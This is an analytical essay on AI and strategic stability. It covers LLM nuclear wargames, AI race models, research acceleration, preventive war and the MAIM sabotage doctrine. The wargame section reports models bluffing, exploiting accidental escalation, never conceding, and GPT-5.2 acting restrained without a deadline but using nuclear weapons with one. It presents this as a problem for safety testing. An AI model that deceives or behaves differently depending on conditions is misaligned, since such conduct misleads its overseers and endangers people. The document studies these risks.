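In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

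On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move, and then decided. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and, privately, what it would actually do, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's move that turn. They chose from 30 options, which Payne scored on a scale not shown to the models.

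| Score | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a minimal one |
| 0 | Return to the starting line |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling begins |
| 450 | Use of tactical nuclear weapons begins |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign |
| 850 | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

Payne also built in accidental escalation. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only the model that had made the move. The opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless.

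Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline, after which the result was final.

| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| Claude's wins and losses | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2's wins and losses | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini's wins and losses | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| Claude's median peak escalation | about 850 | about 850 |
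| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |

(The wins and losses leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it announced restraint and kept to it while its opponents took territory, and it lost every time. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of those games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the games.

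GPT-5.2's opponents did not see the change coming. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. People also recognize dangers and then leave them out of their forecasts. A government could likewise underestimate p, the chance of an attack, if it bases its estimate on how a rival behaved when the rival had plenty of time.

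### What the deadline did to the models

The deadline gave the models fewer turns but did not reduce their time to think on each one. A model on turn 11 of 12 went through the same assessment, forecast and decision as a model on turn 11 of 40, but it had only one turn left. Near the end of a game, a player that is behind cannot recover by waiting and has little reason to protect its reputation, so a gamble may be its best move. Payne's deadline games are therefore closer to a race window, in which a state expects its position to be fixed once a rival gets far enough ahead, than to the president's seven minutes.

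The deadline did not make every model more aggressive. Claude's median peak was about 850 both with and without a deadline, and it lost more often under a deadline mainly because GPT-5.2 had stopped giving way. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose one once, by turn 4 of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice. Payne's main text attributes both cases to accidents that raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000, though some of the footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen it. A choice as high as 950 leaves very little room for accidental escalation short of all-out war.

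The evidence for GPT-5.2's change comes from four open-ended games and eight deadline games. It won six of the twelve, all of them deadline games, which would happen about 3% of the time if the wins had fallen at random. Three of the four open-ended games were against Claude, the strongest player. But GPT-5.2's record against Claude alone went from 0–3 in open-ended games to 3–0 in deadline games, so the choice of opponents cannot explain the whole change.

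The scenarios are a bigger problem. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios and acknowledges that the effects of the two can't be fully separated. A regime fighting for survival might use nuclear weapons even without a deadline. Playing each scenario with and without one would have settled the matter, and other researchers could still do it. The models are also out of date, as their makers have since released newer ones. Payne's suggestion for safety testing still applies to newer models. It is to test each model both with and without a deadline, because GPT-5.2 would have looked harmless in the open-ended games.

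### No concessions

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory move any of them made was a return to the starting line, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9%. Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear move of any kind, and only 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use.

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a player trying to win had little reason to surrender. Some of the models' reasoning also came straight from the scenario. In games about a rising power and a declining one, Claude argued for acting at once because the opportunity might not come again, and mentioned that this was stated in the scenario. Payne counts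 this as strong support for theories of preventive war, which seems to overstate the evidence.

Models had also behaved aggressively in earlier wargames. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario greatly affected their behavior. Payne objects that most such studies used single decisions or very simple pay-offs, so reputation could play no part.

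League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results but did not get them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

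League and Dawson suspect that the aims of a game cause the escalation. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the models' training text, which contains a great deal about coercion and nuclear war-fighting and much less about backing down. Both explanations could be right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that they cannot tell the explanations apart. In their separate Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game world, which they saw as a sign that models repeat their training text. A few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the aims and the way the model enters its moves, would help considerably to separate the explanations. Adding a deadline to half the runs would also test Payne's finding.

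*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University that lends some support to League and Dawson. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives in an Arctic crisis. Over five turns representing about a day, it blocked a Norwegian inspection with armed coastguard ships, cut oil exports and staged media footage, but it stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Its instructions penalised escalation, and specialists on Russia found it too calm to be convincing. Although it played cautiously, some of the attachés felt constant pressure because it answered so quickly.

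### What the experiments have in common

In the Nuclear Biscuit and in Payne's deadline games, waiting meant a definite loss at a known time. The president would lose the silo missiles, and the model that was behind would lose the game. Launching could lead to a much larger loss, but later and with less certainty. Most of the people, and GPT-5.2, acted before the deadline. Neither experiment shows that they did so because they had little time to think, and in Payne's games thinking time wasn't short.

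Details that should have mattered less also swayed both people and models. People changed their choices when "don't launch" appeared on the list, and League and Dawson's models stopped looking for a way out when Red was given a goal. But some people accepted restraint once they saw it as an option, whereas Payne's models had eight concessions available on every turn and never chose one, a difference that should worry anyone planning to take a model's advice.

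Neither result should be read as a forecast of war. Weiner and Kütt's participants knew that nobody would die, and the program ended as soon as they had chosen, so they never faced any consequences. Their inexperience was fairly realistic, though. According to Borger, the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. League and Dawson point out that games, unlike real crises, give human players a strong bias towards action.

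The models played heads of state who answered to nobody. League and Dawson think that in future, people working with AI are more likely to make such decisions than either would be alone, but neither experiment tested that combination. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) warns that decision-support systems introduce their own biases, which can influence how people reason. A tired president and an AI adviser that never suggests concessions might worsen each other's judgment, or they might correct each other if the president asks the right question.

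Real governments can also change their minds when they have time, as Kennedy's did over Cuba. No president has yet had to make the seven-minute decision, so there is no real case to compare with the experiments.

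## How a race between states uses up the time for caution

A government that has a year to decide can test a new AI model, argue about the results and delay the release. But if a rival is close behind, the government loses a month of its lead for each month it spends this way. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and take more risk because each fears the other will get there first. This pressure can use up even a long decision window.

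Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the standard model of this pressure in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

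A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It then wins, and its payoff is about s − D. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. So it stays behind as long as

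(1 − e)s ≥ s − D

which rearranges to

s ≤ D/e

The leader can maintain safety of at most D/e, where D is its lead, and can be completely safe only if D is at least e.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win by cutting its own to just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. With e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, although neither team's ability to build AI has changed.

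A government can therefore make more room for caution by extending its lead or by making defeat less painful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of the lead to get safety right. The formula supports him, since doubling D doubles the safety the leader has room for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead that way. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance, and they think it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do what its makers intended.

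*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes lowering e instead, by having companies promise in advance that the winner will give away part of any enormous profit. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, giving 60% to causes that every team values as highly as its own profit would lower the effective e to 0.2, and the leader could then choose complete safety. But the winner might not keep the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A state with a decisive military advantage would have even less to fear from a court.

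### When more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
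|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only make a likely win more dangerous. A team that knows its own capability takes the biggest risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Once both capabilities are public, a near-tie is enough to make both teams cut safety, and two strong teams can be nearly tied as easily as two weak ones. In the second row, where almost every team is weak, public information does less harm than private information because it shows some trailing teams that they are too far behind for cutting safety to help.

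More competitors make this worse. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the top row becomes 67%.

This result is awkward for intelligence agencies, whose job is to find out how far a rival has got. But the result isn't a good argument for secrecy, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

The result also depends on the assumption that the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

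1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little less safety buys a much better chance of winning. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main numerical example, the switch comes at m = 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one.

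Their best historical case is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries went on publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could see much more clearly what it would take. Secrecy and funding grew, and the project went ahead with its first test although some of its physicists had still not stopped worrying that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. (Their calculations showed that this was very unlikely.)

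The missile race of the 1950s fits the model less well. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Better information would surely have helped, but the Americans had responded mainly by building more missiles, while the model is about taking fewer precautions.

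AI developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve with more computing power. This suggests that the race would be decisive, so learning that a rival is close would do harm.

### The state that is behind

In the original model, a wider gap always lowers the risk, because D/e rises. The later paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If enmity is only moderate, the state that is behind holds off unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the findings, a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. People behave somewhat similarly in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so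 one side's recklessness could spread to the other.

In models from 2026, competitors can watch each other and adjust as they go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which racing can continue indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), however, if the danger persists even after a company stops advancing, the company is restrained by how fast the risk is growing, regardless of how high it already is. A company that already faces a severe risk has "nothing left to lose". Telling governments that AI is already terribly dangerous might therefore do less to slow them than telling them that the next step is much worse than the last.

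*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) looks at the delay between building a model and releasing it. The longer a company can keep its progress secret, the larger the lead it can build before a rival responds, and the greater the temptation to break an understanding that both will go slowly. The same should hold for states, which are better than companies at keeping secrets.

### Would a state hold back if it trusted its rival?

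People who want their country to race usually mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at nearly every mental task, or a superintelligence that far exceeds them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

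Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, as do Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, who call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is now the better choice only if the other side is likely to race. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if

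q > 1/9

so a state needs to be only about 11% confident in its rival. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still be good enough. That figure leans heavily on the 10, however. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the state would have to be more than 50% confident.

The two games differ in what a lone winner gets. Katzke and Futerman argue that it gets very little. Their argument starts from the racers' own premise that an AI could overwhelm a nuclear power's armed forces. Such an AI could do the same to the state that built it, if that state lost control. A race also makes war more likely before the AI is finished, and it dangerously concentrates power among those who run the project.

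The other worked example shows how a sensible government could still choose to race. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, but that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If it counts any Chinese superintelligence as a total loss, safe or not (e = 1), racing carries a 10% risk of that loss and holding back carries a 20% risk, so it races. It would hold back if a verified agreement reduced the 20% to 5%, or if it thought that life under a safe Chinese system would be bad but still far better than extinction.

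If both governments accept how dangerous the technology is, the trust dilemma describes their situation better than the prisoner's dilemma does. A government that dismisses loss of control as science fiction will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race, which gives its rival good reason to race too.

### From a few months to a large gap

A lead of a few months matters more if AI does the research, because the leader can use its newest model to build the next one while its rival has only an older model.

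METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

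Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The fear of helping competitors also keeps governments from seeing how fast the race is moving.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a second METR report, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. At that rate, the models of a developer six months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's models can. If progress became twice as fast for both, a six-month lead would mean tasks about ten times as long.

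If only the leader sped up, its lead would grow. After a year at double speed, a six-month lead would become eighteen months of progress at the old pace.

By D/e, a leader with such a gap could be much more careful. But the prospect of the gap adds to the pressure to skip precautions while the two sides are still close. If the developer that automates research first may become impossible to catch, losing looks worse and a small advantage is more likely to settle the contest, so both e and m rise. The pressure is then greatest just before precautions matter most.

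OpenAI's figures suggest that this point has not arrived. The November edition of *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that results varied widely around this average. The agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

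### Experiments, chips and adoption

Sceptics think other parts of the process will hold AI research back. In a ten-week project, for example, running experiments on chips might take five weeks, and human thought and coding the other five. Even if AI did the thinking and coding instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so its speed could at most double.

It is unclear where this limit lies. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a shortage of computing power did not hold back Anthropic's doubling, which rules out the strongest form of the sceptics' view. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and some new methods may work only at larger scales, which require more chips. Davidson now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner, but considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". If chips are the limit, the state with more of them will keep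 its advantage even if the other automates AI research first.

Judgement could be another limit. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a research direction. OpenAI, where people still set the priorities, similarly concedes in the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress will probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks.

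Rendall and colleagues report the objection that even the most brilliant idea changes nothing until it has gone through procurement and production. If a model designed a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, the state would still need a factory to build it. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep up, and none would gain a decisive advantage.

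These objections apply more strongly to a sudden military victory than to a growing lead in software. Doubling the speed of research is enough to make a rival's progress hard to follow, and a state can launch cyberattacks without building factories.

### Are the United States and China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race to AGI strictly. A state is racing if its actions on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are driven primarily by the aim of reaching AGI before others. Wanting a strong AI industry is not enough. A race also needs a finishing line, which is why people don't speak of a race in gross domestic product (GDP).

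American officials talk as if there were a race between states to develop AI. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

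American policy has been less consistent. The administration has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip there under certain conditions. A government that believed the race was nearly over would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that help it compete. Rendall and colleagues also point out that secrecy and technology controls have not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

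Spending is mixed evidence of a race between states. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, and big American technology companies now spend a larger share of GDP on data centres. But the government paid for the bomb, whereas these companies are racing each other and expect customers to pay for the data centres. Many would build them even if China did not exist.

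The evidence on China is thinner. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, write that both capitals treat AI leadership as a strategic imperative and that leading companies in both countries are racing to AGI. But world leadership in AI could mean better factories and hospitals, and Beijing's recent policy has strongly emphasized spreading AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of those actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat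 on purpose. Technology companies that want less regulation have an obvious interest in promoting the story.

By the strict definition, the companies are racing, the American government is racing more in its speeches than in its policy, and the public evidence does not show that China's government is racing at all. The finding about China calls for some caution, because a state with a secret programme like the Manhattan Project would look much the same from outside.

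Calling the competition a race can make it one. In the trust dilemma, a state races when it expects its rival to, and American speeches about a race could lead China's leaders to expect the United States to race. Rendall and colleagues worry that Beijing may feel compelled to join a race it has so far stayed out of.

### Could going faster make relations calmer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues the opposite in "Racing toward clarity", an essay in a 2025 RAND collection. She argues that faster development of AGI could improve strategic stability, because states may fear the worst when they can't tell what AI will do or who will have it, and reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period of uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues also cite Kreps, among other scholars, for the idea that AGI might reduce the number of wars that begin in a misunderstanding, because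 it would be less prone to human emotion and error.

Rendall and colleagues grant that AGI could help in this way and in monitoring arms control agreements. Their argument amounts to a reply to Kreps, though they do not present it as one. The danger lies in the period before AGI is well understood, when each side can reach its own conclusion about the balance of power and both may expect to win a war. Racing through that period also takes time and money away from research on keeping AI under control, and knowing exactly how powerful its AI is does not help a state that has lost control of it.

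The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues helps narrow the disagreement by separating the cases where clarity about the rivals' positions calms a race from those where it intensifies one. Clarity calms a race when it reveals a wide gap, or when luck matters more than small advantages. It intensifies a race when the rivals are close and small advantages matter more than luck. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, so clarity would probably show both governments that the race is close. Kreps's argument would be stronger if the gap were several years.

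## When a rival's lead creates pressure to strike or sabotage first

A government that is behind in a race can speed up or try to stop the leader. It might try to stop the leader even if the leader sincerely promises not to harm it, because a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise once it is strong enough to break it safely. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon set out the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed it to explain how large, rapid shifts in power cause wars between states that know all the facts and would both be better off with a deal.

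### A promise the stronger state won't keep

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state can fight now, at cost c, and with probability p it wins both prizes. (Here p is its chance of winning, not the chance of an enemy attack.) Fighting is worth

2p − c

If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is that its rival gives up all of today's prize. Tomorrow the rival need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to p′, peace is worth at most

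1 + (p′ − c)

or just 1 if p′ is smaller than c. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.2, the result depends on how far the state expects to fall.

| Later chance of winning (p′) | Fight now | Keep the peace, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (no shift) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

In the last row the declining state attacks, although both sides would prefer a bargain. If the rising state offered all of today's prize and 0.3 of tomorrow's, the declining state would get 1.3, more than the 1.2 it expects from war. The rising state would keep 0.7, more than the 0.4 it expects from a war with the same cost and a 30% chance of winning. But by tomorrow the declining state will gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state will have no reason to hand over the 0.3. The declining state attacks today because it can foresee this.

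If the declining state would still be willing to fight later, the cost of war, c, does not affect its choice between war now and peace, because peace only postpones that cost. A high enough cost still rules out war. With p = 0.7, a war that costs 0.4 or more is not worth starting, however far the state expects to decline.

The model measures the harm of a war relative to the value of the prize, so that ceiling ought to rule out nuclear war over almost any prize. But a government that expects a superintelligent rival to subjugate it may think that everything it has is at stake, and then even a terrible war can seem worth fighting.

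### Doubt about the size and date of the shift

Nobody can tell a government what p′ is in an AI race. Suppose it expects its chance of winning to fall to either 0.2 or 0.5, and the fall to 0.2 has probability x. Peace is then worth 1.3 − 0.3x, so the government does better by fighting only if x is more than a third. This uncertainty can cause a war, because a government that gives the fall to 0.2 a 40% chance would attack, even though it would keep the peace if it planned only for the more likely fall to 0.5.

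Doubt about when the shift will come does more to reduce the pressure to strike, because if the shift is late, the government can still fight in the second period with the same chance of winning. Suppose the government is sure that this chance will fall from 0.7 to 0.2 but doesn't know when, and that it stays at 0.7 until then. If y is the probability that the shift comes before the second period, peace is worth 1.5 − 0.5y, and fighting is better only if y is above 0.6.

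According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is.

American officials faced both kinds of doubt in the early 1960s, when they considered attacking China's nuclear programme. The Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. An intelligence estimate a few weeks earlier had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year, but China tested its bomb on 16 October. The fallout showed that the bomb used uranium, not the plutonium American analysts had expected. The test did shift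 power, but much less than many in Washington had feared.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

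The two-period model gives one possible reason for a leading state to attack first. If the expected losses from war are low enough for a state to consider fighting, it attacks when it expects its chance of winning, p, to fall by more than 1 − p. At p = 0.7, the fall must exceed 0.3. If a new AI system has raised p to 0.95, a fall of just over 0.05 is enough, and the system probably also reduces the state's expected losses. The leader then has a strong motive to attack before its rival catches up.

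The United States was in roughly this position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against the bomb, argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear energy. President Truman made no such threat. The American arsenal was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so this monopoly was much weaker than the one AI forecasters describe.

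Fearon himself doubts that AI would produce such a large shift, and makes his case for nuclear countermeasures in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees "a great deal of hype" in claims about how military AI will affect deterrence.

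Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war over it. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could give the United States and China a reason to fight that has little to do with data centres.

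### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that fears a rival's AI project could also try to sabotage it without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. The theory is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this expectation should deter it from trying.

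The theory's first main premise is that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower everyone else, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, including its allies. Rivals would therefore feel threatened either way. The second is that they could counter the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

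Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, so that a rival has chances to back down before the worst happens.

| Step | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing plans or reading researchers' messages |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's power or cooling |
| Physical attack | Bombing the data centre |
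| Broader hostilities | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

The two-period model shows why a state might choose a step short of war. Suppose that, for the state that expects to fall from 0.7 to 0.2, sabotage reduces its payoff by 0.05 and, if it works, holds the rival back for one period. If sabotage works 60% of the time, it is worth 1 + (0.6 × 0.5) − 0.05 = 1.25, which is better than war (1.2) or doing nothing (1.0). If it works only 40% of the time, it is worth 1.15, and war is better. This assumes that the rival doesn't retaliate.

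Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the arrangement to stay stable by itself. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people, and allow inspections that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre running a chatbot. They also think governments need working sabotage methods and should avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival takes it as a step towards dominance.

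Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation that neither side can prevent, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of attacking first. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear red line and visible attacks, and finds that AI lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these features matter only for retaliation, since a state that disables a dangerous project does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. Their reply is fair on that point, but a state still needs to see what its rival is doing.

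### Whether a government could see it coming

A foreign intelligence service can track a rival's chips and data centres but may find no trace of a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it was built far more cheaply than American companies' models. False alarms are also possible. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and sabotage the wrong project. The spying needed to avoid such mistakes could also cause trouble, because spies who monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods.

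In an invented example, an intelligence service thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a secret bid for superintelligence. Its methods detect 80% of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If the alarm sounds, the chance that the bid is real rises to about 30%, just below the one-third threshold in the example with two possible falls, so the government should wait. A second, independent alarm would raise the chance to 77%. Small differences in the quality of intelligence could therefore change whether a government attacks.

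Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human help. They concede that a vague line such as "AGI" would not work. But companies approach their line gradually. The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided has been rising, and no particular percentage marks the start of a recursion. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI, compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes a little at a time so that its opponent never has a good moment to respond.

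The argument for vague red lines is that deterrence has often worked with them. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But states have little to gain in peacetime by approaching that line, whereas AI companies make money by approaching a red line on AI development.

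Whether a rival could respond in time depends partly on how long a recursion would take. MIRI considers it plausible that one could finish before a rival identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, which they think leaves plenty of time. Even months might not be enough if officials are slow to notice a change and agree on what it means. Sabotage would save time on consultation because it needs no treaty and perhaps no allies, but it cannot make up for late detection.

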